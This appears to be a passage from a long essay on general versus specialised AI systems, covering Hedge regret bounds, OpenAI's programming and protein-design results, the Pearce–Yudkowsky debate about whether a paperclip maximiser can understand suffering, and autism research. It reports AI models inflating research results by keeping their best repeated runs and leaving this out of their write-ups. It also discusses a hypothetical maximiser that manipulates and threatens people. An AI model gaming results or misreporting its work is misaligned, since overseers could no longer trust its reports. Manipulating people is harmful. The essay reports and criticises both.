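A reader objected that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because one must already understand the problem to know which constraints to ignore. The reader also pointed out that chess players sometimes list possible moves and check them one by one. Wentworth replied that this is fine for a small problem, but that most of the work is in reducing a big problem to small ones. He doesn't claim that search is all there is to problem-solving, which also requires gathering information, building a world model and noticing when a plan has gone wrong.

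### Is there a threshold?

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* that training on sufficiently varied tasks will tend to produce a general optimiser. A system could play 1,000 games by using a separate agent for each one and a manager that picks an agent for each input. A single agent could instead learn the skill those agents share, which is how to win given a set of rules. It would need less memory and might be able to play a 1,001st game without more training, whereas the manager would have no agent for that game.

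Ruthenis supports this with a toy model from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Suppose a training process can do P units of optimisation, spread over N tasks that each require a different policy. If it tunes the policies directly, each task gets P/N. It could instead spend f(x) units on building a learner that contributes x units to whatever task it faces. Each task would then get

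(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and a learner takes 600 units to build and contributes 5 to each task, then with 10 tasks direct tuning provides 100 units per task and the learner only 45. The two methods are equal at 120 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, direct tuning provides 1 unit per task and the learner 5.4. Nobody can measure optimisation in such units, and real tasks overlap, but the model does show why both sides can have a point about resources, since building a specialist directly is better for one task and building a learner first is better for thousands.

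Ruthenis also believes that a sharp threshold separates narrow from general architectures. On this view, a general system must be able to model any new environment and have a planner that can use the model. For example, someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe might hear the rules again and have an hour to prepare for a machine that plays at random. They can see from the rules, without playing thousands of practice games, that the centre square is on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so they know where to start. Modelling and planning each bring little benefit alone, because a planner without new concepts can do no better than trial and error, and a system that cannot plan with new concepts has no use for them.

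Critics reply that computers have been able to represent any computable environment for decades, and that people have combined them with general planners many times without a sudden jump in ability. Humans may differ from other animals mainly because language and culture let us accumulate better concepts, which happens gradually. Ruthenis answers that language and culture themselves require the general planner. This makes the claim hard to test, because any accumulated knowledge then counts as evidence that its owner has crossed the threshold. The case that generality is the ability to build specialists doesn't depend on whether there is a threshold, since a system could be slightly, moderately or very good at building them.

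### Choosing between specialists

A system that has several specialists needs a way to decide which of them to trust. The method that commenters on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* had in mind was the weighted majority algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire generalised in the 1990s as Hedge. Suppose there are N specialists and T rounds, and that in each round a specialist loses between 0 (completely right) and 1 (completely wrong). Hedge works like this:

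1. Give every specialist a weight of 1.
2. Pick a specialist at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. When the result comes in, work out how much each specialist lost, including those whose advice Hedge didn't follow.
4. Multiply each specialist's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a small positive number.
5. Return to step 2 for the next round.

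Hedge works because it can do badly only when specialists with a lot of weight do badly, and this reduces the total weight. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best specialist, which ends at e^(−ηL) if that specialist's losses add up to L.

The total starts at N. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is h, the update multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), according to a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. If Hedge's expected losses over all T rounds add up to H, then

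e^(−ηL) ≤ final total ≤ N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

H ≤ L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes Hedge slow to abandon bad specialists, which increases the middle term, and a large η makes it overreact to bad luck, which increases the last one. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

H − L ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

The difference H − L is called regret. With 100 specialists and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.06, so a specialist loses about 6% of its weight each time it is completely wrong. The regret is at most about 152 losses, or 1.5% of the rounds. If the best specialist makes 1,000 mistakes, Hedge should make no more than about 1,152 on average, even though it starts with no information about which specialist is best. Over a million rounds, the regret is at most about 1,517, or 0.15%.

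The bound requires no assumptions about where the questions come from. It also grows very slowly with the number of specialists. With a million specialists instead of 100, the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 263 losses. The larger pool does require more computation, because Hedge runs all million specialists in every round. Solomonoff's mixture also reweights predictors by their record, but Hedge needs only a finite list of specialists and can run on an ordinary computer.

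However, the bound compares Hedge only with the best single specialist. For example, two specialists might answer a series of yes-or-no questions, half about chess and half about the weather. If each is always right in their own field and guesses in the other, each is wrong a quarter of the time. The bound therefore allows Hedge to be wrong a quarter of the time too, even though sending each question to the right specialist would produce no mistakes.

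If the questions are labelled by field, the system can run a separate Hedge for each one. With 10 fields, 100 specialists and 10,000 rounds, this increases the maximum regret to about 480, but regret is now measured against the best specialist in each field. Alternatively, a commenter suggested that specialists state probabilities and be less confident about questions further from their area.

Step 3 is also a problem for a system that acts, because it requires the results Hedge would have had by following each of the other specialists, and an agent usually sees only the results of what it did. The standard version of Hedge for this situation has a regret of up to √(2TN ln N), which is about 3,035 losses in the example with 100 specialists, or 30% of the rounds.

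### Combining specialists from different areas

Hedge doesn't answer Armstrong's objection about specialists from different areas. Armstrong asked how a social bot and a stock market predictor should interface, and how anyone would automate building such interfaces.

Suppose the leader has ten days to divide between raising money at court and repairing the ships. Each day at court raises a tenth of the money, each day on the ships does a tenth of the repairs, and the chance of success is the product of the two fractions. The courtier recommends ten days at court, and the shipwright recommends ten days on the ships. Hedge picks one of these plans, both of which are certain to fail. Spending five days on each task would give the expedition a 25% chance of success.

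The specialists can still be useful if the system asks them for forecasts instead of recommendations. The courtier can say how much money each number of days would raise, and the shipwright can say how many repairs each number of days would allow. A planner can then compare all eleven ways to divide the days, but only if it knows that the two fractions multiply, which neither specialist can tell it. In a real expedition, somebody would have to learn how the parts of the problem combine, which is itself a form of expertise.

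One commenter replied that this is a problem only in practice, because in principle all prediction problems reduce to predicting one binary sequence, so there is only one area. Armstrong asked whether this principle might mislead us, since people don't learn to deal with each other by predicting bits. The commenter insisted that, in principle, people do learn this way.

The reduction is valid, but it doesn't solve Armstrong's problem. One can encode everything about the court, the ships and the crew as a single string of bits, but the shipwright then predicts only some of them. Hedge competes only with the predictors on its list, so unless one of them already models how money and repairs interact, Hedge has no good predictor to favour. The expedition also sails only once. For a single round with 100 specialists, the bound on regret is 1.5 losses, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of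 1.

### General and specialised systems compared

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes close to a controlled comparison. In 2024 the company entered the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with o1-ioi, a system it had adapted to the contest. The system generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each subtask and used a complex procedure designed by people to choose which ones to submit.

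OpenAI later ran a newer general model, o3, on the same six problems, with only 1,000 sampled solutions per problem and a much simpler selection method. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi and passed the gold medal threshold. It had learned to generate, evaluate and refine its own solutions, which partly reproduced the hand-designed strategy.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because o3 was a later model with more recent training data. It shows that a better general model can outperform an older one with specialised additions, but those additions may still have helped the older model, and they could have helped o3 too.

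OpenAI's protein-design tests of November 2026 had more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. A partner company, Onava, made and tested the proteins.

In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. Success also varied greatly between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026),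 on the Japanese site oaoage, attributes 18 of the 35 successes to one target and only 1 to another.

General models did better in tests on a computer:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed structural feature | 43.7% (unreleased research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
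| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Small proteins that bind in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised models' help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, separate experiment) |

GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on building around a fixed feature. Some of the computer results may also reflect memorised answers. The general models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. This is what AlphaFold does, so Goldfeder and colleagues' example of the value of specialisation still holds.

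OpenAI has also built specialists for this field. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, which the company trained on protein sequences with added information about their evolution and function.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using large language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. But they use the language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding, so this is not evidence that general models are replacing AlphaFold for predicting protein structures.

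### Doing the task, calling a specialist and building one

These comparisons mix together different ways a general system can do a task. If someone asks it for a chess move, it could work out the move itself, send the position to an existing engine, or write a new engine and run it.

A system that works out its own moves can match or beat the engine without emulating it, just as o3 outscored o1-ioi with its own solutions.

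A system that calls a chess engine gets exactly the engine's moves by the engine's own process. The whole system therefore emulates the engine in both the behavioural and the process sense, although its general part may contain hardly any chess knowledge. That part must still determine when to call the engine and how to use its output. This only works if somebody has already built the engine. GPT-6.2's binding proteins depended on existing specialised models in the same way.

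Sotala's idea depends most on the ability to build specialists, and there is some evidence that general models have it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, given a brief prompt, found a training configuration, selected the processors and ran the script for post-training another model. Post-training follows a model's main training and develops particular skills and behaviour. An OpenAI employee later clarified that Sol had not come up with all of this itself. In both cases, the model carried out a method that people had already worked out.

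There is no sharp line between doing a task and building something to do it. To design a protein that binds to one target, an OpenAI model first proposed ways the protein and its target might interact. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would allow those interactions. That code was a small specialist that the model built for a single job. OpenAI describes this as design without specialised models, which is accurate in that the model didn't call on any.

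### Inventing new methods

Building a specialist with a known method is easier than inventing a better method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI models could invent one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, recently developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen it, and neither had internet access.

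Neither came close to the human method's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task, 15% remained, and Sol seems to have got that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Even if a method does nothing, random variation will put the best of ten runs about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is a serious fault in a builder of specialists, because somebody else has to check whether each specialist works.

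Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human one. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the human method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the original paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

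This was a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. It is also a very demanding test of skill acquisition, because the models were trying to find a new post-training method, which is a better way of producing skills in general, whereas a person can learn chess without discovering a new way to learn.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to draw a related distinction. AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much of research it isn't. Hedge also depends on easy verification, since it can't update its weights without a loss for every specialist in every round.

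## Whether understanding another mind requires sharing its experience

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that a mind that has never felt anything like agony can't understand a person in agony, however well it predicts that person's behaviour, because it doesn't know what agony is. By contrast, a chess engine can win a game, and a designed protein can bind to its target, whether or not the system behind the result feels anything. If Pearce is right, a general-purpose optimiser could have enormous computing power and still not understand something that any empathetic person does.

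### Full-spectrum superintelligence

Pearce uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind without such gaps. He provisionally lists six things it would need:

- a single, unified experience of the world, put together from many separate processes in the brain
- a self
- the ability to take other minds' perspectives, including nested ones (what he thinks that she hopes)
- a way to tell what matters from what is trivial
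- the ability to reason about many kinds of experience, such as dreaming or echolocation
- formal reasoning, the mathematical and rule-following skill that IQ tests measure

Faster computers help with the last of these, but Pearce doubts that they help much with the others. He sees a paperclip maximiser as a narrow, rule-following mind that has only formal reasoning, and calls it "recognisably autistic". Research on autistic people contradicts much of what he means by this label.

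Pearce's argument about knowledge assumes, provisionally, that every mental state is identical with some physical state. If so, what pain feels like is as objective a feature of the world as the mass of the electron. Pearce concludes that a mind that can't gather information about this feature is missing something basic, so it can't be superintelligent. He imagines a tribe of people blind from birth, one of whom takes a drug that makes him see. The man insists that the experience is important, and sighted people know he is right, but he sounds mad to the rest of his tribe. Pearce thinks we are in the tribe's position with respect to most possible kinds of experience.

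Pain also seems to demand a response. Someone whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first working out whether they should. Pearce argues that agony includes the feeling that it must stop, and he doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense. He extends the argument to other people's pain by appealing to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which seeing someone get hurt causes a similar sensation in the observer. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a general version of this ability. It would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it could not hurt anyone wantonly, for the same reason that a person could not leave their hand in a fire.

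Pearce debated these ideas with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), co-written by a user called crazy88. In one of its examples, Jane can order monkfish, which will be good or terrible depending on the chef, or a hamburger, which any chef can make edible. Under a cautious rule that compares the worst outcomes, she should order the hamburger. Pearce objected that this is irrational because Jane ignores the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat slit. Pearce's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his comments, compares her to someone who spends the savings she will need in old age. Her future wish not to be destitute is stronger than her wish to spend now, but it is easy to discount because she can't feel it yet.

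### Knowledge and motivation

Pearce claims that nobody can fully understand agony without feeling it, or something like it. He also claims that anyone who does fully understand it wants to prevent it, whoever is suffering.

Understanding agony might require having felt it, and understanding it might move anyone to care about it, but either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps only people who have had bad burns know what they are like, but some of those people are indifferent to other people's burns. Or perhaps a good enough description can teach anyone what agony is, and everyone who learns it is moved. If the claim about knowledge is true, there are limits to what an optimiser that feels nothing could understand. If the claim about motivation is true, an optimiser that did come to understand agony could no longer care only about paperclips.

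### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejects both claims. His paperclip maximiser builds its world model much as Solomonoff's predictor would, and it takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It doesn't enjoy paperclips or suffer without them. Yudkowsky argues that if a superintelligence can accurately calculate how many paperclips each action would lead to, then such an agent is also possible, because someone can connect the result of the calculation to the machine's motors.

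People are part of the world, so the maximiser models them too. On Yudkowsky's account, a human brain runs on pleasure and pain and contains a model of itself, parts of which are hidden from the person. Happiness seems desirable in itself because the person can't see that the feeling encodes an instruction to seek it. The maximiser can see this, and it knows how much a particular person wants to be happy and why they write papers about how happiness is impossible to describe. Although it has never been happy, it can use this knowledge to manipulate people, and nothing they do later will surprise it.

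This argument relies on Yudkowsky's view of knowledge as the ability to rule out possible states of the world. Suppose the maximiser thinks it equally likely that a man with a burned hand would pay at most $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 for a painkiller. If it studies his nerves and past behaviour and rules out every amount except $1,000, it has gained two bits of information. If feeling the burn would not change this forecast or any other, the maximiser has nothing left to learn in this sense.

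He also tried to explain why this seems wrong. When we imagine a mind that understands happiness without feeling it, we imagine our own mind with the feeling removed. Something is obviously missing, because we think about happiness by remembering the feeling. He added that even people who doubt this explanation shouldn't be confident that it is false when they admit they don't know why happiness is so compelling.

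Yudkowsky then applied Pearce's standard to Pearce himself, using a hypothetical paperclip maximiser whose feelings compel it to make paperclips. If understanding an experience means being motivated by it, Pearce doesn't understand this creature, because he isn't compelled to make paperclips. If he can understand the creature without sharing its motivation, a maximiser can understand him without sharing his.

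Pearce accepted part of this. He replied that if a feeling of "clippiness" exists, humans are ignorant of it and could remedy that by adding something to their brains that lets them feel it. But he saw no evidence that anything could feel valuable independently of pleasure and pain. Scientists might be able to turn a person into a paperclip fanatic, but only by connecting his idea of paperclips to his brain's pleasure and pain centres. If they cut the connections, paperclips would lose their appeal. Agony, by contrast, is bad without any connection to an outside object.

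This may be true of human fanatics, but Yudkowsky's maximiser has no pleasure centre to disconnect. Pearce's remedy also causes a new problem, because a creature that could feel both agony and clippiness would fully understand both, and by his standard both would have to motivate it. Pearce asked how it would choose between them, and wrote that he was "floundering". If the creature can choose paperclips, then fully understanding agony doesn't guarantee that it will prevent agony.

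### Bats and colour scientists

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether understanding another mind requires sharing its experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel observed that we can find out how a bat's sonar works, and can imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in our mouths. But he argued that imagining this tells us only what it would be like for us to live like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He concluded that we don't yet understand how minds could be physical, not that they aren't.

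In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson argued that, since she already knew all the physical facts, some facts are not physical. He later rejected this argument.

Jackson's thought experiment about Mary seems to support Pearce, but it also supports Yudkowsky. Mary knows all the physical facts, including how people's mouths and hands move, so even in her room she can work out what anyone will say about red. Jackson agreed, and held that the facts she learns only by seeing red have no effect on anything physical. A system that didn't know those facts would therefore predict behaviour exactly as well as one that did.

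Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis denied that Mary learns any new fact. According to Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988), she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience of seeing red. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles and then learns to ride one gains a skill rather than information. If Lewis is right, an optimiser that feels no pain could have all the information about pain and still lack a skill.

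That skill may be useful for empathetic simulation, which is quick and requires no theory. An optimiser that can't simulate others this way has to make its predictions another way, perhaps with far more computation. It could match an empathetic person's behaviour without copying the process behind it.

Against Lewis, Michael Tye points out that someone looking at a specific shade of red knows what it is like to see it, but may be unable to remember the shade a minute later or tell it from a similar one. Knowing what an experience is like therefore seems to involve more than Lewis's abilities. Other philosophers say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who has memorised a map of a town, arrives in the main square and realises that this is the square on the map. None of these views implies that Mary would make more accurate predictions about other people after she leaves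 the room.

Pearce also argues, more practically, that no real machine could know as much as Mary. To predict a person's behaviour from physics alone, it would have to solve equations for all their atoms, which would take longer than the age of the universe. A man's simple habits are enough to predict that he will walk to the bus stop again today, but not how he will think and talk about his experiences. People can also hear a prediction and prove it wrong by doing something else.

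This leaves out a model whose detail falls between atoms and habits, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still know that light and noise will make it worse, that the patient will want to lie down, and which drugs are likely to help. Pearce wrote in 2012 that there was no evidence that digital computers could ever understand how people think and talk about consciousness. Language models now discuss the subject fluently, and nobody has shown that they feel anything, so this part of his case looks much weaker.

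### Psychopaths and the meaning of "understand"

A participant in the 2013 debate offered psychopaths as a counterexample to the claim about motivation. He argued that they know very well when other people are suffering and use this knowledge to manipulate them.

Pearce agreed that a psychopath can know that his victims suffer, and can often predict people better than they can predict themselves. But he thought psychopaths still have a cognitive deficit, because the illusion of being the centre of the universe, which we all have, is stronger in them than in most people. If a psychopath could represent a victim's perspective as though it were his own, hurting the victim would be like hurting himself. Similarly, in his view, a bully who enjoys watching someone panic has misrepresented panic, which is not enjoyable. An electrode in the right part of the brain might make a person find everything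 funny, even their own child drowning, but this wouldn't make drowning funny.

The participant accused Pearce of shifting the goalposts, which is partly fair. If being unmoved is enough to show that someone hasn't understood, no psychopath could ever be a counterexample. Pearce does have a separate test, which is whether the observer feels the other person's pain. But someone who can't bear a friend's pain may either help or leave the room. A maximiser that found human agony unbearable could switch off the part of itself that felt it and go back to making paperclips. Pearce would say, correctly, that it had lost some knowledge, but it would have understood agony fully when it decided to stop feeling it.

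In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands caressing, hitting or pushing away other hands. Brain regions that are active when a person does or feels these things first-hand responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. In Block's terms, the offenders seem to have the capacity for empathy but not the disposition. This is some evidence against Pearce's idea that psychopaths can't represent a victim's perspective, although a brain scan can't show how much the offenders felt.

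Another participant questioned the idea that a paperclip maximiser must be poor at understanding people. He imagined one that knows nothing about machines but has talked several dozen villagers into making paperclips by hand. In return, it advises them on their personal problems, and it has become the village's psychotherapist. Although it cares only about paperclips, it would be odd to say that it doesn't understand people.

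A further objection was that the two sides disagree only about the word "understand". Yudkowsky is right if it means being able to model and predict, while Pearce is right almost by definition if it includes suffering when others suffer. Pearce answered that he wanted to know what echolocation feels like as well as how bats behave, and that someone can want this without believing in objective moral truths. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about knowledge, since whether Mary learns a new fact doesn't depend on how we use the word. The claim about motivation is more vulnerable, because including motivation in the definition of understanding doesn't change what any agent will do.

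Pearce also compared the maximiser to someone building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that a maximiser that really grasped agony would stop, just as an inventor who really grasped the second law of thermodynamics would. But the inventor would stop because the law shows that the machine won't work, whereas a maximiser that learned about agony could still expect its factory to produce paperclips.

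Another of Pearce's points works against his own position. Yudkowsky had said that happiness seems desirable because the mind misreads its own instructions to seek it. Pearce objected that pleasure and motivation can occur separately: acting on the brain's opioid system while blocking dopamine can produce bliss without desire, and the reverse can produce desire without pleasure. Yudkowsky answered that people who have felt the bliss of heroin still want it again afterwards. But if bliss without motivation is possible, a mind could know exactly what bliss is like and, at least at the time, not be moved by it. Something similar seems to happen with pain, since people with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say they feel pain but don't mind it. Pearce could reply that this isn't agony, but it suggests that feeling a pain is different from wanting it to stop.

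### Suffering inside a model

The maximiser described so far feels nothing, but one participant argued that it couldn't model people accurately without suffering. If its model of a person is nearly perfect, some part of the maximiser works the same way as the person. If pain depends only on how a system works, as functionalists believe, then that part is in pain when the person is. We say that a person is in pain even though only part of the brain produces the pain, so we should say the same of the maximiser.

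Yudkowsky replied that a model can match outputs without matching causes, and gave an example from mathematics. A sequence starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also in powers of 2. To get the next number, every 2 is changed to a 3 and 1 is subtracted. The result is written in powers of 3 in the same way, every 3 is changed to a 4, 1 is subtracted again, and so on. Starting from 4, or 2^2, the next number is 3^3 − 1 = 26, followed by 41 and 60. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that all such sequences eventually reach 0, but the number of steps it takes from 4 has more than 120 million digits. A program that followed any of these sequences to the end and reported the final number would always answer 0, and so would a program that prints 0 without following any sequence.

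A maximiser could use a simple rule to predict that people will pull their hands out of fires, and applying the rule would involve no feeling. Predicting what someone will say in a long conversation about the burn is much harder, because an accurate model might have to reproduce much of what happens in that person's mind. Nobody knows how much a model can leave out and still predict well, or how much it has to leave out before it no longer feels pain.

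Yudkowsky accepted that some of the maximiser's models would quite likely be sentient. A designer who cared about this might want a test that could show that a computation is not a person, which Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate. The machine could then run only the computations that pass. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to use such a test.

Even if a model suffers, its suffering need not affect what the maximiser does. One participant compared the maximiser to a thrown rock, which won't swerve to avoid someone's head even if "suffering is wrong" is painted on it. Another said he would design a maximiser so that its models of people were separate from the part that chooses actions. That part might receive only a forecast, such as a 90% chance that a particular person will give in to a threat. If giving in would lead to 1,000 more paperclips, the threat's expected gain is 900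 paperclips, and the calculation doesn't include the modelled person's pain.

The separation also weakens the comparison with the human brain. The brain's pain systems are connected to the systems that control attention and movement, so pain affects what the whole person does. If a maximiser's models have no such connections, pain in one of them is arguably not pain in the maximiser as a whole.

It is less clear that every kind of mind could keep its models separate. A participant asked whether more of a system might have to become conscious for it to use what its conscious parts know. A comment on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a 2019 repost of part of Pearce's paper, points out that humans model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves. A superintelligence that didn't work this way would have no obvious reason to develop empathy. A defender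 of Pearce replied by conceding that an AI without consciousness could "take over the world", and maintained only that it would be unable to investigate unfamiliar kinds of experience.

### What each side grants

| | Pearce | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural emulation | Possible with infinite time and memory, but doubtful for real digital computers | Possible without any feeling |
| Process emulation | Impossible on an ordinary digital computer if minds depend on quantum effects | Possible, but often unnecessary |
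| Having the same experience | Requires the right physical machinery, probably biological | Quite likely in a faithful enough model, but the system running the model needn't share it |

Pearce's doubts about digital computers rest largely on his conjecture that the brain unifies its experience of the world through quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as a single system. He admits that this view is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that heat destroys such states in the brain within about 10^(−13) seconds, which most researchers consider far too short to be useful. Pearce replies that the conjecture is testable. If it is false, he has much less reason to doubt that a digital computer could emulate a person's behaviour and inner processes, but he could still argue that a mind without feelings doesn't know what agony is.

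### "Autistic" and "mind-blind"

Pearce describes formal reasoning as "autistic" and IQ tests as "mind-blind". The second term comes from autism research in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll called Sally, who put a marble in a basket and left. Another doll, Anne, then moved the marble to a box. When the researchers asked where Sally would look for the marble, 16 of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box. Most of the other children, including those with Down's syndrome, pointed to the basket. Baron-Cohen later called this apparent difficulty "mindblindness".

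Pearce goes much further, writing that "autistic intelligence cannot begin to understand its own mind". Even the 1985 study doesn't support this, since four of the autistic children gave the right answer. In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau (2019) argue that several of the best-known findings have failed to replicate. They also report that performance on theory-of-mind tests depends heavily on language skills, and that different tests often give conflicting results about who has a theory of mind.

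*On the ontological status of autism* (2012), by the autistic sociologist Damian Milton, argues that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world differently. Milton calls this the "double empathy problem", and uses it to challenge the assumption that the difficulty is only on the autistic side.

Edey and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Takes Two* (2016). They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to act out mental states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the mental state when an autistic person had moved the triangles.

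Studies of conversation have given Milton's theory mixed support. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass on a story in chains of eight people. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more of it, as the theory predicts. But in a larger study of 311 people that Crompton and colleagues published in 2025, mixed chains did about as well as the others. Neither study suggests that autistic people are worse at passing on information. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah argue in *The Double Empathy Problem* (2024) that researchers have defined the theory too loosely to test it properly.

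If Milton is right, people understand each other better when they have similar experiences, which gives some support to a mild version of Pearce's claim about knowledge. But non-autistic people would then also be "mind-blind" towards autistic people, so the term would be a poor name for a style of reasoning that only some people have.

Research on empathy for pain also contradicts Pearce's picture. *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism* (Bird et al., 2010) reports brain scans of autistic and non-autistic adults taken while someone close to them received a painful electric shock. The insula, which is also active when people are in pain themselves, responded less in people with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but autism itself made no difference to the response.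 Autistic people feel pain and can respond to other people's, so they are a poor model for a paperclip maximiser that does neither.

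## Whether a generally capable system must be flexible in how it reasons

Part of Pearce's complaint about the paperclip maximiser is that it has only one way of thinking. Someone who rejects his views about pain might still agree that a mind with nothing but formal reasoning can't be generally capable. People calculate when they do their taxes, brake from habit when the car in front stops, and imagine themselves in a friend's place when they comfort him. A person who could only calculate would probably fail at the last two.

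### Many styles or one method

The argument that a general system must be flexible generalises from such examples. A generally capable system is one that can reach many goals in many environments. Different environments suit different cognitive styles, so a system that can't switch styles will fail in many of them and isn't generally capable.

The opposing argument is that only results count. On Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's score depends on its rewards, which normally depend on what it does, not on how it decides. (An exception would be people supplying wire only to a machine whose program couldn't lie.) A machine with fast enough processors could brake in time by calculating where every car will be a second later. AIXI uses the same decision rule in every environment and still has the highest possible score.

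But the argument for flexibility is more plausible for systems that, unlike AIXI, have limited computing power. The realists about intelligence whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe would treat different styles of reasoning as approximations of one ideal, such as maximising expected utility within limits on computing. Pluralists answer that different limits on time, memory and energy lead to strategies that differ in kind. Clark's nutcracker, for example, can remember thousands of places where it has stored seeds, while other birds find their way by different means. This doesn't show that any one animal needs several strategies, though, since each species manages with its own.

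### Strange intelligence

The argument for flexibility also depends on how many goals and environments a general system has to cope with. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that we can't rank all intelligent systems on a single scale, because there is no neutral way to list every goal and environment and weight each one. People can't function in the deep sea or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

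Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. This distinction is roughly the one between behavioural and process emulation. They expect AI to be a strange intelligence, superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. Even within one field, it may combine remarkable insight with mistakes that few people would make.

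They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass people in at least one area and fall well short of them in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems, and points out that they would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match an ordinary person. She warns that anyone who expects AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the concept of savant syndrome, which the term seems to refer to.)

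One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. They compare such errors to the optical illusions that fool people, which we don't treat as evidence against human intelligence. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers fooled by doctored images were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against the common criticism that such errors prove a classifier has no real grasp of its categories.

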